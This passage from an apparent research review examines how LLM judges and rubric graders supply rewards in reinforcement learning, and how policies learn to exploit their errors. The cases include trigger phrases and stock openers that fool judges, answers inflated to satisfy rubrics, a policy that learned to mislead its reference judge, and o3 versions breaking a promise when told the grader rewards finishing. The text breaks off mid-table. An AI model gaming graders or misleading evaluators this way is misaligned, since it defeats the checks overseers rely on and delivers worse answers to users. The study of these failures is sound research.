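### Judging code without running it

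Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models to judge, without running the code, whether short Python programs met a written requirement. The models rejected many correct programs, and they rejected more when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Jin and Chen suggest that such a prompt pushes models towards finding faults.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and found that many of the programs labeled correct had bugs. The original code for checking the MBPP programs defined its tests but never ran them, so it passed 252 buggy programs.

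| Share of correct programs rejected | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag, after further checks for defects | 3.7% | 5.9% |

(The first two rows cover Python only; the last two also include Java.)

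With the checked labels, the newer models accepted only about 1% of buggy programs. This is good evidence that current models can review short programs well, and that errors in the answer key can make a judge look several times worse than it is. The last row may make the models look slightly better than they are, because Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected, so defective programs that every model accepted could still count as correct.

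The explanations and fixes may be worth the extra rejections. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its proposed fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time. Farrag estimates that for every 100 submissions, 10 of them buggy, the longer prompt adds about two false rejections and yields nine working fixes.

Good results on short programs may not carry over to other code. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, in which 12 current models reviewed computer hardware designs. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. False rejections are therefore likely to be the main problem with such reviewers, and users would need to measure them for their own model and type of code.

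### Choosing a checker

A rule is usually best when a correct answer has few possible forms, such as a whole number or a multiple-choice letter. It takes little compute, gives repeatable results and is easy to inspect. Developers can test it with Xin's method, and can also check that it rejects answers with small changes that do alter the meaning.

For code, running tests is better than relying on a judge if the tests cover the requirement. Running a few easy examples adds little. When Farrag showed the models the results of running the examples printed in each requirement, false rejections fell by only 1.5 percentage points, and with the most carefully checked labels the change was indistinguishable from zero. A formal proof checker gives the strongest guarantee, but only where it is practical to write the claim and its proof in a formal language.

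An LLM judge is worth using when there are too many equivalent answers to cover with rules, or when the work is an argument in ordinary language. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly found that a strong model verifier mattered most for problems whose answers were hard to check.

A rule-first hybrid combines the two. The rule checks every answer, and the judge re-examines only those that the rule rejects. The hybrid's error rates are

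r = r_rule × r_judge

a = a_rule + (1 − a_rule) × a_judge

where the judge's rates apply only to answers that the rule has rejected. The second check can therefore reduce false rejections but can never reduce false acceptances. If the MATH-500 rates applied unchanged to the rejected answers, a hybrid would cut false rejections from 10.4% to 1.7% but raise false acceptances from zero to 33.6%. Such a weak judge would do more harm than good in most uses.

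The 1.7% is optimistic, because correct answers that a rule rejects also tend to be hard for a judge. One 7-billion-parameter model tested by Huang and colleagues accepted 88% to 94% of all correct answers, but on average only 59% of the correct ones that the rule had rejected. At the 59% rate, the hybrid in the example would reject 4.3% of correct answers.

A model trained to compare answers did much better. On the hardest of the four maths data sets, adding it to a rule raised the share of correct answers accepted from 87.7% to 97.6%, while precision fell only from 98.8% to 98.0%. A school or developer can test whether a hybrid works this well on their own questions by having people check a sample of the answers that the rule rejected but the judge accepted, since any new false acceptances will be among those.

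## What a judge's errors do when they become rewards

Wrongly passing a pupil's answer usually affects only that pupil's mark. In reinforcement learning, the same error also changes the policy, which changes the answers the judge grades next. The harm depends more on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error than on how often the judge is wrong.

### Random errors

Suppose a judge's errors are random, so that the false acceptance rate a is the same for all wrong answers and the false rejection rate r is the same for all correct ones. Let t be the true reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer then earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − r, which gives

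expected reward = a + Jt, where J = 1 − a − r

J, called Youden's index, is the average reward for a correct answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. The constant a is part of every answer's reward, so it cancels when the training code subtracts the group average, leaving the true reward multiplied by J.

For the two checkers tested on MATH-500, J is 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896 for the rule and 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502 for the LLM verifier. The program that rejects everything has a J of 0, even when most answers are wrong and its accuracy is therefore high. J is therefore a better guide than accuracy to what a policy can learn from a checker.

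*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how J affects a whole run of GRPO. If J is above zero, correct answers receive more reward than wrong ones on average, and the share of wrong answers shrinks. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction. If J is below zero, wrong answers receive more reward on average, and the policy gets worse. The researchers checked this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to write Python, with random errors in the rewards at different rates. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

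In this theory, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier, so noise changes only the speed of training, though the delay can be long. Late in a run, cutting the share of wrong answers to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as much training if there are no false rejections, and ten times as much if there are. Developers stop training at some point, so a delay can look like a lower final score. In the Python experiment, a perfect verifier led to a score of 20.8. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers with a J of 0.3 led to 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

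One likely reason false acceptances do more harm is that the training code divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, s. On average, the advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/s. If the policy gets 10% of its answers to a question right, this gap is 3.3 with a perfect verifier. With a J of 0.5, it falls to 2.3 if all the errors are false rejections and to 1.0 if they are all false acceptances. On a question the policy gets right 90% of the time, the gap is 1.0 with false rejections and 2.3 with false acceptances. False acceptances therefore do the most damage on hard questions, where the policy has the most to learn.

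### Errors the policy can repeat

Suppose the policy writes eight wrong answers to a hard question and the judge accepts one. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If the error was random, each of the eight was equally likely to be accepted, and these updates cancel out over many groups. But if the judge accepted the answer because it opened with a particular phrase, every wrong answer that opens with that phrase gets the same boost, and training makes the phrase more common.

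The phrase can be rare at first. If it appears in 1% of answers, about 8% of groups of eight will contain it, or roughly five groups in a batch of 64 questions. A judge whose only error is to accept wrong answers that contain the phrase starts with a J of about 0.99, higher than the rule checker's on MATH-500. Once every answer contains the phrase, a is 100% and J is 0. A J measured before training is therefore weak evidence about whether a judge has an exploitable error.

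In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding errors to a perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums with several decimal numbers. Before training, both models answered about 20% correctly.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
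| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

(Share of new problems solved in a single attempt after training.)

Random errors and systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after training with random false rejections. A policy can usually get around a systematic false rejection, but not if the checker rejects every answer in a whole subject. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the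 language. Both models then got better at arithmetic, but with these unwanted habits.

The checker that accepted near misses caused training to plateau. Within about 50 steps, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from.

The two keywords had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of an otherwise normal solution. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest.

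They then repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage mostly led to a plateau. Those with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common before training, but tended to fade if they were rare. For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers at first, and the trained model repeated its instructions and solved only 2% of problems. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of answers at first, and the trained model stopped using it and solved 89% of problems.

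The initial error rate did not predict how well training went. A checker that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, started with fewer false acceptances than one that accepted both. Training with it still went worse, probably because the one-sided error taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate. The main patterns held across three repeat runs and on a 32-billion-parameter model. The experiment is strong evidence of how these errors affect training, but not of how often real judges make them, because the team introduced every error deliberately and used a single arithmetic task.

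### Collapses with real judges

Real judges can cause the same collapse. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which compared each response with a reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's responses consisted only of the same stock phrase announcing that reasoning would follow. The judge marked about 90% of all the responses correct.

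An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this weakness, because the same judge agreed closely with human markers on normal answers (Cohen's kappa 0.88). When Zhao and colleagues gave judges only stock openers or punctuation in place of answers, this one accepted 67% of them on average, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 12%. These are old models, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Among the Qwen judges, the largest were more vulnerable than the mid-sized ones. The team suspects that a large model solves the question itself and then compares the reference with its own solution instead of the response it is supposed to judge.

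Huang and colleagues saw a similar failure with a small verifier they had fine-tuned to compare answers. It did well on a fixed set of answers, but during training the policy learned to exploit it. The reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts on the same work, and training eventually collapsed. Training with a rule-based checker remained stable, but such checkers can be exploited too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studies checkers with realistic faults, such as accepting the first number in a response, and finds that their false acceptances are structured enough for an optimizer to exploit.

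One successful run doesn't show that a judge is safe. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten runs with the same set-up on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. They also describe a systematic error that did little harm. Faulty tests for short Python tasks raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on new tasks changed by only 0.20. The false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps, perhaps because they shared no feature that the policy could exploit across tasks.

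### "Good enough" or "destructive"

Two 2026 studies appear to contradict each other. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks. They randomly selected questions at a set rate and reversed every test result for all the answers to those questions. At rates up to 20%, the late validation score was within 1 point of the 89.0 reached with clean results. The loss was about 2 points at 30% and much larger from 40%. These estimates are imprecise, and the true loss at 20% could be almost 3 points.

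Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise. It changes each reward from x to 1 − x, which flips the sign of every advantage and leaves its size the same. The average advantage is then

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

so at 20%, the policy still gets 60% of the clean signal. The team also drew the errors afresh each time a question came up, so a question with reversed results would probably have correct ones the next time. When they corrupted results for individual answers or tests at a rate of 10%, the best score fell by about 3 to 5 points, against less than 1 point for whole groups. Most of these comparisons rest on only one or two runs.

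Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported a similar tolerance of wrong rewards in mathematics, in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied the effect of training on wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes. An earlier study had found that training on such keys worked almost as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the keys and discarded 16.4% of them, mostly because they were actually correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of maths benchmarks when trained on the remaining keys than when trained on correct ones. It did no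 better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

Calculating J for a single question shows why a wrong key does so much harm. The checker rejects every correct answer, so r is 1. If 40% of the wrong answers match the key, a is 0.4 and J is −0.4. Such matches were common because the keys came from mistakes the model already tended to make, and its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys. The checker also uses the same wrong key every time the question is repeated.

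An average over all the questions hides this. If 10% of the keys are wrong in this way and the checker is otherwise perfect, the average J is still 0.86, but the policy is learning a particular mistake on one question in ten. The measured drop was 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

The two findings are therefore compatible. A policy can tolerate many errors that change at random, but errors that repeatedly reward the same mistake do lasting harm. The second finding matters more for LLM judges, because they tend to repeat their errors. In Plesner and colleagues' study, a 30-billion-parameter judge that predicted test results led to a best score of 87.1, against 90.0 for real tests, while a 4-billion-parameter judge led to only 70.4. With the smaller judge, the true score later fell while the judge's reward kept rising. They ran each judge only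 once and don't claim to know why this happened.

The type of error doesn't fully explain its effect on training. When Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, although the resulting J of 0.4 should only have slowed learning. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, though part of that loss may have come from leaving out a standard limit on the size of updates. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as answer keys, accuracy fell well below its starting point. Hardly any answers would match such a key, so J should be close to zero, and the policy should have failed to improve rather than become worse.

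Zhu and Kang also have the best evidence on naturally occurring errors. They checked 600 training questions that ask a model to turn plain English into a database query, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original questions than after training on the corrected ones.

### How far the evidence reaches

In their review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi also found that false acceptances that a policy can exploit do the most damage, sometimes even when they are rare at first. The evidence comes from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and the policies rarely have more than 32 billion parameters. None of the studies trains an agent on long tasks with an imperfect verifier.

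The reliance on Qwen may make noisy verifiers look less harmful than they are, because even random rewards can raise a Qwen model's score. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. It could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

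This weakens the evidence for tolerance of reward errors more than the evidence for collapse. Egashira and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems for every step, so their models can't have memorised the answers. The Python results don't depend on MATH-500 either, and Plesner and colleagues found a similar tolerance at 10% noise in GLM4 9B, a model from a different family. But their benchmark had only 90 validation problems, and a few good runs on it can't establish an error rate that is safe for other tasks.

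### Repairing wrong rewards

A rising reward can't show whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge, because a correct answer and a wrongly accepted one both earn 1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves more broadly that ordinary training does not, in general, provide enough information to detect wrongly accepted answers, or to guarantee that a change will reduce them without also losing correct ones. Repairs therefore need information from outside the training loop.

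If developers know a and r, they can correct the reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / J

With the LLM verifier's MATH-500 rates, a pass counts as 1.32 and a fail as −0.67. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. A smaller J makes these numbers larger, which makes the updates noisier. The training code must apply the correction after standardising the rewards within each group, because standardising removes any constant shift or rescaling.

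Cai and colleagues developed this method and a second one that needs only r. The second method can estimate r during training by having a small language model recheck some answers that the rule rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the planted errors were false rejections tied to format. With real verifiers, the gains over an uncorrected rule were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimated the error rates from a labelled sample and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

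These corrections assume that the same error rates apply to every question. When Zhu and Kang made half the answer keys wrong and gave the second method the true error rates, the method did not consistently improve results. Nobody has tested either method against an exploitable error. The only remedy in the review that worked for wrong keys was to check and correct them.

Developers can also make the judge harder to fool by training it on the kind of response it wrongly accepts. Zhao and colleagues had a model write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them all as incorrect. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judge accepted only 0.1% of empty responses on average, including kinds it had not seen in training, and its agreement with people was still high (kappa 0.90). But they tested the judge only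 on fixed responses, and a policy in training might find other bad responses that it accepts.

Gupta and Joshi describe a test of hardening during training. Fine-tuning a judge on phrases that had fooled it cut the average number of false acceptances per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found phrases that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so hardening needs to be repeated as new weaknesses appear.

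A simpler defence for maths questions is to leave the question out of the judge's prompt, so that it compares only the response and the reference answer. On school word problems, this cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance of empty responses from 88% to zero. On general reasoning questions, the acceptance rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers to it mean the same thing.

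The remaining option is to use trusted verdicts for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps was mostly enough for training that would otherwise have plateaued to keep improving, though with a delay. The policy usually kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so it had almost no effect, while the perfect checker continued to reward correct answers. Preventing the "python" collapse required using the perfect checker every second step.

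Moya and colleagues audit some of the answers and use the results to correct the training update, which makes errors the judge accepted less likely and correct answers more likely. The method worked in simple simulated tasks and with one language model. Their proof requires the correction to outweigh the effect of the false rewards. This fits the arithmetic experiment, where the "python" error needed far more trusted checks than the milder errors did. If half of all training steps need a trusted verifier, using a cheap judge doesn't save much money.

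## Rubric rewards: wrong verdicts and incomplete rubrics

For tasks without an answer key, such as giving medical advice, an LLM judge's rubric scores can serve as the reward. This reward can be wrong because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or denies credit for one that it does. It can also be wrong because the rubric is flawed. For example, if no criterion covers a bad answer's main fault, the answer can get a high score even when every verdict is correct. A better judge makes fewer wrong verdicts, but it doesn't correct a flawed rubric.

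### From three criteria to one reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. The judge returns g = 1 if the criterion describes the answer and g = 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = [Σ⁺ w g + Σ⁻ |w| (1 − g)] / Σ |w|

where Σ⁺ adds over the criteria with positive weights and Σ⁻ over those with negative ones.

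Suppose the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, and the rubric has three criteria:

- The answer recommends about 150 units over the first four hours (weight 5).
- It explains that this is only a partial correction, because correcting too fast can cause complications (weight 4).
- It recommends the full calculated dose without mentioning the risk (weight −1).

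An answer that gives the right dose without the explanation earns (5 + 0 + 1) / 10 = 0.6. If the judge wrongly credits the explanation, the reward rises to 1. An empty answer earns 0.1 for avoiding the fault.

The weights matter less in training than they seem to, because group-based training divides by the spread of the rewards. If 16 answers would otherwise tie and one is wrongly given credit for a criterion, its advantage is +3.87 whether the weight is 5 or 0.5.

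### The gains claimed for rubric rewards

Much of the recent work builds on a method from the training-data company Scale AI. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Larger models used a reference answer to write a rubric for each question, with 7.5 criteria on average, and GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen's answers.

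The team compared two ways of producing the reward. In one, code added up the weighted verdicts. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The second did better overall. Compared with a judge that gave a mark without any rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. However, it leaves the weighting to the judge, which makes it harder to check whether a reward follows from the criteria.

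The 7% figure is more trustworthy because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's errors would also have scored well on HealthBench.

Some of the benefit also came from the reference answers. In a separate experiment on HealthBench questions, training with plain marks led to a score of 23.9%, and showing the judge a reference answer raised it to 31.7%. Training with rubrics written without a reference gave about the same score (32.0%), while rubrics written from a reference gave 35.9% and physicians' own rubrics gave 34.8%.

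### When a weak judge supplies the reward

In 2026 another Scale AI team, which included several of the same people, tested how much of the rising reward was real. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics. In each subject, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models that had no influence on training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judged the same answers against the same rubrics.

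Every 25 training steps, the team picked out the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. It then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of the new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

If the new credits have a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a total weight of 8, the rate is 40%.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
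|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that the panel unanimously rejected. This share rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

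The study also reports each judge's false acceptances and false rejections, but as shares of all verdicts, whereas the formula for J needs the conditional rates a and r. For GPT-4o-mini in medicine, the published shares are 10.3% and 6.8%. If the answers actually met 30% of the criteria, a would be 10.3 / 70 = 14.7% and r would be 6.8 / 30 = 22.7%, so J would be 0.63. Using the published shares directly would give 0.83.

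The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't learning to trigger the judge's errors, because once real improvement stops, most new credits will come from chance changes in the answers and from the judge's mistakes. HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, are better evidence of harm. When trained with the weak judge, the policy improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. The weak judge's errors erased about a fifth of the earlier gain, but the policy still finished well above where it started. The team ran each set-up only once.

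The panel is also an imperfect standard. Against about 3,200 human expert verdicts per subject, its members scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, which averages performance on met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this measure, the weak judge is only slightly below the panel. Requiring all three models to reject a credit makes the estimated exploitation rate more conservative, but it can't remove errors that the models share.

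### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the panel unanimously rejected. GPT-5.4 described why each error happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three families. The examples below are illustrations based on the bicarbonate question.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that the judge wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|---|
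| Meeting part of a criterion is enough | 36.0% | States the dose formula and applies it to the patient | States the formula but never uses it |
| Something unstated counts as stated | 34.6% | Explains that the first dose is only a partial correction | Gives the dose and leaves the reader to infer the rest |
| A loose match counts as an exact one | 29.4% | Warns about correcting the acidity too fast | Mentions that bicarbonate can have side effects |

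The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The most common error, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. A separate yes/no check for each half might prevent this. In medicine, sending each existing criterion to the judge in its own call, without splitting it, changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.

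### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the team looked for a cheaper sign that the policy had stopped improving. The method compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write 10 answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers with the rubric in the prompt.
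3. Calculate the same quantity for the same answers with only the question in the prompt.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

The result, which the study calls the self-internalization gap, is normally negative. For example, if the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

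In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of when the panel's reward peaked. The weak judge's own reward was not a useful warning because it kept rising to the end, or nearly to the end. The gap also had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, but this is weaker evidence than the match between the peaks, because two quantities that both rise for much of a run will usually correlate strongly.

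However, the signal is measured against the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric itself is wrong. With the strong judge, both the signal and the policy's rubric score kept improving until the end of training, while the answers got worse in ways the rubric barely measured.

### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a higher rubric score meant a better answer by comparing the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the model it started from. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged the answers without it.

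| Rating without the rubric (1–7) | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

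A longer answer includes more of the required facts, but it can also contain more false claims. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria (which reward including a required fact) contained more incorrect claims, though the proportion of claims that were incorrect hardly changed. A single criterion against false statements does little to prevent this, because an answer that already contains one false statement loses no further points for adding a second.

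The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since nobody trained a policy on a rebalanced rubric to see whether the problem went away. The judges without the rubric were still instructed to rate conciseness, count false claims and prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors, so some of their preference for the original model may come from the prompt. No people compared the two sets of answers. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss than the drop in conciseness, because even a patient who wants a thorough answer wants it to be accurate.

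A rubric can also reward a mistake directly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the reasoning that the absence of trials meant the probability was zero. An answer written to fit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, and an honest answer scored 36.

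Under rubrics from eleven models, a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 such questions. These rates are uncertain, since changing only the model that checked for dishonesty moved one rubric writer's rate from 33% to 76% on a harder subset. The dishonest answers came from a strong model that had read the rubric, whereas a policy in training has to discover them through its rewards. The study therefore shows that automatically written rubrics can reward dishonest answers, but not how often a policy would learn to give them.

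### A judge that agrees more can train worse

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested whether developers could choose a judge by its agreement with a trusted standard. They made GPT-OSS-120B the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its marks from 0 to 9. Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training a policy, and the reference judge marked the results.

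Some of the small judges gave a mark immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges had also learned from the reference judge's written reasoning.

| Judge used for training | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's marks for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
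| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100. B stands for billion parameters.)

Agreement on a fixed set of answers didn't predict what happened in training. Training with the judge that had the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking, while training with the one that had the lowest led to high marks. Rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 87.8 to 89.7 but did not prevent the hacking.

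The high marks were also misleading. When the team read answers from a policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to mislead the reference judge instead of doing what users asked. They inspected more than 100 answers, and all used the same general approach. Warning the reference judge about this approach in its instructions did not help.

The approach also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, and a different format. The policy, a modified Llama model with 8 billion parameters, beat the benchmark's baseline in about 90% of creative writing comparisons and ranked above several much stronger models. Two other policies did less well. The result shows that a policy can learn to exploit a judge that never supplied its rewards, perhaps because the small judge had copied the reference judge's weaknesses along with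 its reasoning. It doesn't show whether the approach would work on judges from other developers, since OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the reference judge.

### Which biases a policy finds first

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one known bias at a time:

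reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b

A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a particular feature and to 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature while the ordinary score stalled or fell.

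The timing varied widely. Wang and colleagues explain the variation with an odds ratio measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. The ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. For example, if 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones have the feature, the ratio is (0.2 / 0.8) / (0.1 / 0.9) = 2.25.

| Rewarded feature | Training tasks | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
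|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed layout | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

On each set of tasks, the policy was quicker to exploit features that went with good answers, presumably because training was already making them more common. Self-praise was rarer in good answers, so the policy took longer to exploit it. Training with the self-praise bias still lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the added bias raised it to 47.4. Six runs with one small policy are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a short trial run could miss a serious bias.

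The team also built an AI agent that, without access to the ordinary score, searches training logs for the start of hacking. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. All six test runs contained hacking, so that figure doesn't measure false alarms.

### Learning to side with the grader

A policy might learn to work out what its grader rewards and provide it, which is more general than learning one judge's weakness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, looked for this behaviour in OpenAI's model o3. It used versions from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training.

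They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one experiment, the first copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the second copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that gave no weight to the grader's preference should not shift towards the grader's side when the two preferences are swapped.

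| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
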